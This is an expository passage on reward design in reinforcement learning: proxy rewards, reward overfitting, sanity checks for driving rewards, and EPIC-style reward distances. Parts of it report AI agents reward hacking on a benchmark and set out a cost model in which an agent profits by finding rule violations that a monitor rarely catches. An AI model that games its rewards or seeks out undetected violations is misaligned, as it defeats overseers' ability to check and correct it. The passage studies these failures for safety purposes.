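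The assumption of independent values is the easiest to dispute. People who dislike one blackout will dislike most others, so a designer can teach many preferences at once. A further theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes with identical values, and $p_{\text{att}}$ then refers to whole groups. The researchers argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But if a broad group is almost always attainable, $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer give a reason to expect catastrophe, though a small bound wouldn't prove that the proxy is safe.

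A designer can also limit optimisation, and the paper includes a theorem in favour of doing so. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent chooses a distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. As long as some of those policies may turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there are a proxy and a $\lambda$ that beat $V_0$. The experiments agree that moderate optimisation can help. The reference scores in Gao's study peaked before they fell, and Wang's model had a true accuracy of 30.5 percent in mathematics when training stopped early. But the theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find the right $\lambda$, and both teams located the best stopping point with a score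 that designers of real systems often lack. Stopping early also gives up whatever a more capable agent could have achieved.

Another reply is to improve the graders. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that tests AI agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hacked 4.1 percent of the time, while models from several other companies hacked more than 10 percent of the time. Frequent hacking is therefore not inevitable in capable models, though these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to better graders.

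Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that improving an imperfect monitor doesn't remove the underlying incentive. Suppose an agent earns $M$ for completing a task, breaking a rule raises its chance of success by $\Delta$, and a monitor detects the violation with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $C$. Breaking the rule pays whenever

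$$\Delta M > qC.$$

With $M = 1$, $\Delta = 0.3$ and $C = 2$, a monitor that catches 30 percent of violations makes them a net loss for the agent, which gains 0.3 and loses 0.6 on average. But if the agent finds a kind of violation that the monitor catches less than 15 percent of the time, breaking the rule becomes a net gain. More training can help the agent find one, so it may make the agent less safe. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no penalty deters violations that the monitor never catches.

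Finally, a designer can keep updating the proxy, as Ibarz's team did while their first agents were learning. This drops the assumption of a fixed proxy, and the paper itself suggests that learning people's preferences continuously could reduce risk without limiting capability. Updating works only if people notice faults in the proxy and correct them before those faults do serious harm. In April 2026, according to Xataka, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. A review found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Human reviewers had already seen warnings about some real faults and dismissed them as false alarms.

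## What happens when people write and tune rewards by trial and error

Designers create most rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch the result, adjust the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls this loop iterative reward design and mentions a less respectful name, "graduate student descent".

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. All but two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent and 15 by plotting a performance metric. Six had plotted the return under the same reward they were changing. When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings.

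Each trial tests the reward in one learning context, meaning the algorithm, settings and environment the designer happens to be using. A change to the reward that makes up for a badly chosen learning rate can look just as good as one that expresses the task better, and the designer keeps both.

### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call the result reward overfitting. Let $D_1$ be the learning contexts in which the designer tried the reward, and let $D$ be the wider range of contexts that matter. Write $F(r, D)$ for the average score, on the performance metric, of policies that learn from reward $r$ in the contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

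$$F(r_1, D_1) > F(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad F(r_1, D) < F(r_2, D).$$

Suppose one reward scores 90 with the designer's algorithm and 10 with another algorithm, while a second reward scores 70 with both. The designer will choose the first reward, although its average over the two algorithms is 50. The idea of overfitting comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data well and do badly on new data. Here the algorithms, settings and environments take the place of the data.

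### Testing thousands of rewards

To find out how common this is, the team returned to Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each episode lasted 200 steps. $F$ was the total number of steps without hunger across all of training, so it measured how fast the agent learned as well as how well its final policy performed.

A reward in these experiments is a list of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The team let each number take nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded lists that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates.

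Deep reinforcement learning was too slow to test so many rewards, so the team used 107 handwritten rewards from practitioners in a second experiment. All of them made the right policy optimal in at least the easy layouts of the grid. The team trained agents with Q-learning and three deep algorithms, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C.

The team then ranked the rewards in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order in two contexts, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

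| Rewards | Contexts compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | $\gamma$ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
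| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at $\gamma = 0.99$, it has only about a 54 percent chance of also doing so at $\gamma = 0.8$. PPO and A2C were the exception, because their rankings agreed to some extent and $F$ itself was the best reward for both. In each of the other five pairs of algorithms, the two algorithms had different best rewards.

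Some rewards worked in one context and failed in another. The team retrained agents 1,000 more times on the most striking cases. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger (out of 400,000) at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

Under this reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty and 0.1 per step once it has drunk. Drinking therefore loses the agent at least an extra 0.05 immediately, and helps only once it reaches the food. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. At $\gamma = 0.5$, eating forever is worth at most about 2 on arrival, and nine steps earlier it is worth at most about $2 \times 0.5^9 \approx 0.004$. This is less than the 0.05 lost by drinking, so the best policy is never to drink, and therefore never to eat. At $\gamma = 0.99$, eating keeps 91 percent of its value over the same distance.

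This failure is a metric gap, because lowering $\gamma$ changed which policy was best. The learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, and all the agents in the comparison of algorithms used $\gamma = 0.99$, so the differences between those agents must come mainly from how well each one learned. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], for example, DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes and A2C averaged 107. The team had picked this case because it was extreme, and in 30 further runs the averages were closer, at about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

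Ten runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings, and noise pushes tau towards zero. When the team retrained the top reward for $\gamma = 0.8$ 1,000 times, it averaged about 88,000, while [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the top reward for $\gamma = 0.99$, averaged about 107,000 in the same context. It would help to know how well two sets of runs in a single context agree. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because in 16 of 18 follow-up tests, the top reward for one context did significantly better there than one of the top three from another context.

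Both of the other tests involved the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which did at least as well as the supposed winners at $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. This reward is $F$ after rescaling and a harmless downward shift. But at the higher learning rate it averaged about 54,000, while another reward averaged about 77,000.

### Thirty practitioners and one gridworld

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if their agent ranked in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the rest used a four-by-four one. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained another agent.

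Participants tried about four rewards each. Every available algorithm could learn from $F$ directly, yet 97 percent of participants added some shaping. Despite their own advice, Sutton and Barto also add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of the agents in their textbook.

To test whether a submitted reward expressed the task, the team computed the reward's best policy directly, without learning, using the participant's discount factor. They compared that policy's score on $F$ with the score of a policy computed from $F$ itself. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, but only 47 percent did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53 percent of participants had submitted a reward that didn't encode the task in every layout, which no improvement in the learning algorithm could have fixed.

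One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. These values seem sensible as a rating of the four conditions, since being both hungry and thirsty is worst and being neither is best. But an agent that is hungry and not thirsty receives 0.5 on every step, and it can stay in that condition by standing at the water and drinking.

The agent can instead fetch food. It drinks and sets off, but at each step there is a 0.1 chance that thirst returns, which forces it to turn back. If it reaches the food in time, it eats until thirst returns and then walks back to the water. The following averages are calculated for such trips on the four-by-four grid, where the food is three steps away in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest.

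| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst returns | 73% | 39% |
| Reward per step, fetching food | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step, staying at the water | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of steps without hunger, fetching food | 53% | 23% |
| Share of steps without hunger, staying at the water | 0% | 0% |

The reward is valid when the food is close, because the agent earns more by fetching it than by staying at the water. When the food is far away, most trips fail and the agent spends much of its time walking back thirsty, so it earns more by staying at the water and never eating. The participant had treated a means as an end, as in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues.

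The team analyzed what participants said while working and found that 83 percent reasoned this way, rating how good each condition was and turning the ratings into rewards. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would be in each condition. The participant who submitted the reward above was one of them, and remarked that an agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but the submitted reward still had this fault. Training an agent with food and water close together wouldn't have revealed the fault.

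### How many participants overfitted

The team could look for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was valid in at least the easiest layout. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward these participants had tried. They counted a final reward as overfit if an earlier one beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger under any of the three algorithms. That margin is 4 steps per 200-step episode. By this test, 15 of the 22 (68 percent) had overfitted. One participant had tried a reward with which DDQN averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, then submitted a reward with which it averaged 1,031.

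This test is looser than the formal definition. It counts a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one under any of the three algorithms, but the final reward might still be better on average. When the team compared averages over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 percent) had overfitted. The definition also requires the final reward to be better in the context where the participant chose it. Neither test shows this, because neither uses the participant's own algorithm and settings. Some participants may have chosen badly or been misled by a lucky run.

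All of these results come from one small gridworld where $F$ is known exactly. They may understate the problem because the reward has only four numbers, none of which depends on the agent's position, so there was little opportunity for shaping. They may also overstate it because participants had only an hour, and a designer with several weeks might have noticed an agent that never eats.

Other studies suggest that practitioners find it hard to judge a reward by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the same gridworld. They showed 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and asked them to choose between pairs of rewards. With only this information, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time on average, and 55 percent of them did no better than chance. The team determined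 which reward was better by training three algorithms with many settings, so that no reward would rank higher just because it suited one of them.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task whose reward has eight weights. Participants adjusted the weights to match an expert's choices between pairs of landings, without training any agents. Five participants saw only the return their weights gave each landing. They made about 50 adjustments each, and agents later trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, so one of the five rewards must have worked nearly always and the other four almost never. Six other participants, who also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, averaged 63 percent.

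### People without training in AI

If experts make such mistakes, people with no background in the field might do worse, and might find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 30 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged.

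Fifteen participants watched a video of the target behaviour. They then specified it once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by giving points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. About 18 percent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 percent of the rewards. The usual mistake was to list a fact in the goal that is true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot ends by putting the suitcase down. A reward can give points for such a step and still produce the right behaviour.

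The marking was somewhat more lenient for rewards. A reward that allowed behaviour besides the intended one still counted as correct, whereas a goal with a missing fact did not. Without those rewards, the share of correct rewards would be 38 percent, still about twice the share for goals. But the advantage disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards were correct, although only five people took part. When another 15 people gave points only for facts, not for actions, 67 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards were correct.

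A separate group of 15 picked which of three videos matched a specification. They were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards. People still preferred goals. Writing a reward took them about 1.8 times as long, and they rated it as more work.

This is consistent with what happened in Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues chose tasks that had no randomness, no way for the agent to get stuck in a loop, and only six or seven facts each. The practitioners' typical mistake was to reward a condition that an agent could maintain indefinitely, and these tasks left little opportunity for that mistake. Participants also had to reproduce only one demonstrated behaviour from one starting point, not write a reward that would still work when the layout changed.

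### When a language model runs the loop

Systems such as Eureka automate this loop, but their candidate rewards vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

The same paper examines whether revision brings rewards closer to the one supplied with the benchmark, which the language model never sees. It compares four systems on ten robot-arm tasks, using a measure of distance that ignores potential-based shaping. The revisions improved the policies, but over five rounds the distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. A smaller distance also did not predict a higher score.

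One would expect this if the search finds rewards that suit the training algorithm, but it doesn't prove overfitting, since the benchmark's reward is itself only one person's attempt to guide learning. Training a second algorithm on the same rewards would test for overfitting more directly. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) gives some further evidence. On a few tasks, including one with a simulated quadcopter, its system found rewards that did very well under the search conditions but could generalise poorly.

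### How a tuned reward biases a comparison

Reward overfitting can also mislead researchers who are comparing algorithms. In an ablation study, they estimate what one component of a method contributes by removing it and measuring how much performance falls. Suppose they tuned the reward with the component in place. The scores below are invented.

| | Reward tuned for the full method | Reward tuned for the reduced method |
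|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90 | 75 |
| Reduced method | 60 | 88 |

A researcher who fills in only the first column will conclude that the component adds 30 points, and one who fills in only the second will conclude that it does harm. If each version gets the reward that suits it, the difference is 2 points. The same bias arises when researchers tune a reward for their new method and then use that reward to train an older method as a baseline. Scoring every agent on $F$ doesn't remove the bias, because the reward has already affected what each agent learned.

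Castro compares tuning rewards to tuning an algorithm's settings. One team reported that its method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on a version of the Atari benchmark with limited training, but another team found that Rainbow was significantly stronger once its settings were properly tuned. Researchers now routinely worry about how settings were tuned, but they are less likely to ask who tuned the reward and for which algorithm, perhaps because a reward looks like part of the problem rather than part of a solution.

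### When tuning is legitimate

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the second reward as freely as a learning rate, provided they keep the first fixed and use it to judge which version of the second is better.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, worked in this way. They first trained PPO on Lunar Lander with many combinations of one algorithm setting and one reward weight. The best weight for distance from the landing pad moved a great deal as the settings changed, while the best weight for tilting hardly moved. So they let a search program tune the weights and the settings together. It selected them by a separate task score, such as landing time or distance walked, which the agent never received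 as a reward. The team then retrained each winning combination with ten new random seeds. These are the median distances for a simulated humanoid:

| What the program tuned | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights only | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings only | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

Tuning the reward weights helped SAC more than tuning its settings did, and the reverse was true for PPO. Comparing the two algorithms after tuning only the reward would therefore have favoured SAC. Tuning both wasn't always better than tuning one. On Ant, a four-legged robot, PPO did about as well when the program tuned only PPO's settings.

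The separate score $F$ has to be good, because tuning will exploit its faults as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The designer can fix such a fault by correcting $F$ and scoring the earlier policies again, since their old scores measured something else.

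How far a tuned reward needs to transfer depends on how the designer will use it. If a company runs only one algorithm on one machine, it doesn't matter whether the reward would fail with another algorithm, because the wider range of contexts in the definition then contains only that algorithm and machine. But the range includes environments as well as algorithms. The reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] works well on a four-by-four grid where the food is always three steps from the water. The participant's mistake was to submit it for a grid where the food could be nine steps away.

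## Checking a reward against the objective before training

The usual way to check a reward is to train an agent on it and watch the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can make a good reward look bad, if the algorithm fails to learn from it, and can also make a bad reward look good. Suppose a designer prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The designer would have found the fault without training anything by comparing the rewards for B and C.

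### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks and apply them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

In Check 1, the designer looks for unsafe shaping by asking whether each reward term measures an outcome or is advice on how to drive. Advice needs either a known guarantee, such as the one the potential-based form provides, or a good argument that it is harmless. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. Some of these papers rewarded the car for overtaking, and others penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or having its turn signal on. Such advice can be wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from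 moving over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A reward term that measures a real outcome can also conflict with safety. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would prevent a crash. But if the weights are right, the fuel penalty is tiny compared with the crash penalty, and any trade-off the agent makes between the two improves the overall result. In contrast, an agent that sacrifices good driving for lane-keeping points makes the overall result worse.

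Check 2 compares the reward's ordering of two trajectories with an ordering that nearly everyone would accept. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns, without discounting, for nine of the ten rewards they had studied in depth. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Three of the nine rewards show the range:

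| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a system trained in that simulator | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A study of crossing intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA reward, the car earns 1 point for every metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The calculations depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would reverse the order.

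The two rewards that passed still had to face check 3, which asks how much risk a reward tolerates. It uses three trajectories: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. The indifference point is the probability of success, $p$, at which the gamble and the default are equally good:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and crashing scores −900. Then $0 = 100p - 900(1-p)$, so $p = 0.9$. An agent that maximises this reward will drive as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues assume that each crash happens halfway along the route:

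$$\text{km per crash} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\Big) \times \text{route length}.$$

On a 10 km route, this is $(9 + 0.5) \times 10 = 95$ km per crash. Few people would get into a car that crashes that often, so a penalty of 900 is less severe than it may look beside a reward of 100.

For the intersection reward in the table, $p$ is 0.835, so crashing once in every six crossings, or once every 110 metres, is acceptable under that reward. The other reward that passed check 2 broke even at about one crash per kilometre, which is about 2,000 times the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate in the paper.

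A designer can also start with an acceptable crash rate and calculate the crash score it requires. For a limit of one crash per million kilometres on the 10 km route, with the other two scores unchanged, a crash would have to score about −10 million. One objection is that an agent that still drives badly would then correctly learn never to move, and would stop improving. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin training with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and the reward that defines the task doesn't change.

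Check 4 looks for loopholes and normally requires a trained policy. When the designer sees bad behaviour, they estimate the return of that trajectory and of a minimally edited copy without the bad behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned their rewards to remove them. They did find a subtle one, in which a racing car stayed in the middle of the track, where its reward was highest, instead of taking the fastest line.

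The remaining four checks are quicker:

- **Missing attributes (check 5).** A reward is indifferent to whatever it leaves out. If it pays for progress and ignores the passengers' comfort, the car may accelerate and brake violently.
- **Redundant attributes (check 6).** A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. The designer can split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, and then count repairs once.
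- **Trial-and-error design (check 7).** All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward until the agent behaved well, with the risk of overfitting that Booth's team later measured.
- **Incomplete specification (check 8).** If a paper omits the discount factor, the termination conditions or the length of a time step, its authors may not have thought about them enough. Writing them down can reveal a problem.

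Checks 2 and 3 seem the most useful for the effort, since they need only arithmetic and a few trajectories. But someone has to think of the right trajectories, and the checks don't measure how far a faulty reward is from a good one.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour, so comparing them number by number doesn't work. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a three-step method from Gleave and colleagues, removes the differences that never affect the best policy before comparing them.

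**Remove shaping.** For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, EPIC replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states. If the designer has added a potential $\Phi$, a high $\Phi(s)$ lowers the reward for this move, but it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels it. The term for leaving $s'$ cancels $\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

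EPIC normalises the scale of the two adjusted rewards. It evaluates both on a sample of moves, which the paper calls the coverage distribution, then subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

The correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of numbers gives the distance $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. $D$ is 0 when the rewards match on the sample after these adjustments and 1 when they are exact opposites.

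In a small example of the first step, an agent in state A or B can stay or move to the other state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One designer adds potential-based shaping with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$. Another adds a bonus of 9 for moving from A to B, but no penalty for moving back.

| Move | Potential-based shaping | After step one | One-way bonus | After step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.48 |
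| A to B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 2.48 |
| B to A | −10 | 0 | 0 | 2.03 |
| B to B | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2.03 |

The potential-based shaping disappears. The one-way bonus leaves a reward for moving in either direction and a penalty for staying put, which is the fault that made the bicycle go round in circles. Suppose the original reward is 5 for every step that ends in B. Adding the potential-based shaping gives a reward at distance 0 from the original. Adding the one-way bonus gives a reward at distance 0.34, if the four moves count equally, and changes the best policy from staying in B to moving back and forth.

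EPIC can also detect differences that don't show up in the agent's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy, so they can't be told apart by watching a trained agent. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, because on a slippery grid only one reward makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile.

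A small distance comes with a guarantee. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the discounted return under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B).$$

If $R_A$ expresses the performance metric, the left side is the metric gap. $K$ is at least 1 and grows if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the sample. The bound is loose because, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is at least 1,600 times the typical size of a reward, while a return is around 100 times that size. The bound therefore guarantees very little when the distance $D$ is above roughly 0.06.

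In practice, the distance was more informative than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for a maze and trained new agents on each. Two rewards were within 0.07 of the true one, and their agents scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. The other two were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their agents scored about −27 and −31. These two rewards also did badly in a second maze where the wall had moved.

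### Avoiding impossible moves

EPIC's first step pairs states drawn independently at random, which is a problem for learned rewards. Many of the resulting moves are impossible, such as a household robot jumping across a room in a single step. A handwritten formula still gives such a move a meaningful value, but a neural network's output may be arbitrary because its training data included nothing similar.

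Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of how the environment moves. Their method, DARD, keeps the three steps but changes the averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still pair states that don't follow one another, but they are close together, so the errors are smaller.

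On a simulated robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from numerical labels with one learned from preferences. With moves sampled from random actions, the results were:

| Learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Score of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, while EPIC reversed them. But their DARD distances are close together even though the agents' scores are far apart, so DARD is better for ranking rewards than for predicting how well agents will do.

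Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the environment staying much the same after training. It also works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because subtracting the averages then leaves little except noise. This happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance.

Both methods measure the distance from one reward to another, so a designer needs a reference reward that is known to be right. Benchmarks provide one. For a new task, a designer who had such a reward would usually use it, unless it took too much computation. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a reference, researchers can still compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. Agreement is fairly weak evidence, since methods that learn from the same people may repeat the same mistakes.

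### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People find it hard to write a correct reward but often easy to say which of two trajectories is better. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such judgements in place of a reference reward. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward and discount factor rank the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

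$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

$P$ counts the pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, $Q$ the pairs they rank in opposite orders, $X$ the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ the pairs that only the person ties. The person can also rank gambles, which tests whether the reward reflects their attitude to risk. In the paper's example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely 90 percent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below staying parked but agree with the reward on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

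In an endless task, rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. If those distributions differed, shaping could reverse a comparison because it subtracts the potential of the starting state.

The 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty under three conditions, making four choices in each. They were right 65 percent of the time when they had only the expert's ranking, 93 percent when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95 percent when they saw a plot comparing the rankings as well. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the ranking alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot. They also seemed to work faster, but that difference was not statistically significant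 and left out the time it takes to produce a ranking.

Two features of the study made it an easier test of the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make. And in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger per episode, so most choices were between a reward that could work and one that failed almost completely. Rewards closer in quality would probably be harder to tell apart.

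The number of trajectories a person must rank depends on the task. For 54 rewards in the same gridworld, Muslimani and colleagues compared coefficients from small sets of trajectories with coefficients from 1,200. The two resulting orderings of the rewards had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83 with 12 trajectories and 0.93 with 25. A reward can have a high coefficient and still make a serious error. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that gets one pair wrong still scores 0.97, even if its error is to rank a crash above staying parked.

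In the 2026 Lunar Lander study, some designers saw the coefficient as a score while adjusting weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used it in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* to score finished rewards in tasks where training takes substantial resources. Their system, EARS, has two language models discuss a task and write a few measurable features. It then asks for preferences between imagined outcomes, such as fewer critical Covid-19 cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules, and fits weights to the answers.

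The team compared each reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories with that of a known reward. One task was to give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient while minimising health risks. When a language model wrote the reward directly from a realistic description of this goal, the average coefficient was 0.27. EARS, with a language model answering the preference questions from the same description, reached 0.85. A much more detailed description did not help the direct method, which scored 0.21. EARS also did better in most of the other settings, but not when balancing traffic speed against safe distances with the realistic description.

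### Treating the written reward as evidence

These checks all ask whether a written reward is right. *Inverse Reward Design* instead assumes that it may be wrong and asks what the true reward could be. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, build on its model of the designer. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the designer wrote while thinking about environment $M$, and let $r^*$ be the true one. The model assumes that

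$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, R^*(\xi_{\tilde r})\big),$$

where $\xi_{\tilde r}$ is the best trajectory in $M$ under the written reward, $R^*$ is that trajectory's true total reward and $\beta$ says how reliable the designer is. Designers are likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

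Suppose a designer tests a car's reward only on dry roads. Two possible true rewards give every dry-road trajectory the same score, but only one penalises speed on wet roads. The written reward therefore doesn't change how likely either one is. A cautious planner that takes both into account will slow down when it rains, even though the designer wrote no rule about rain.

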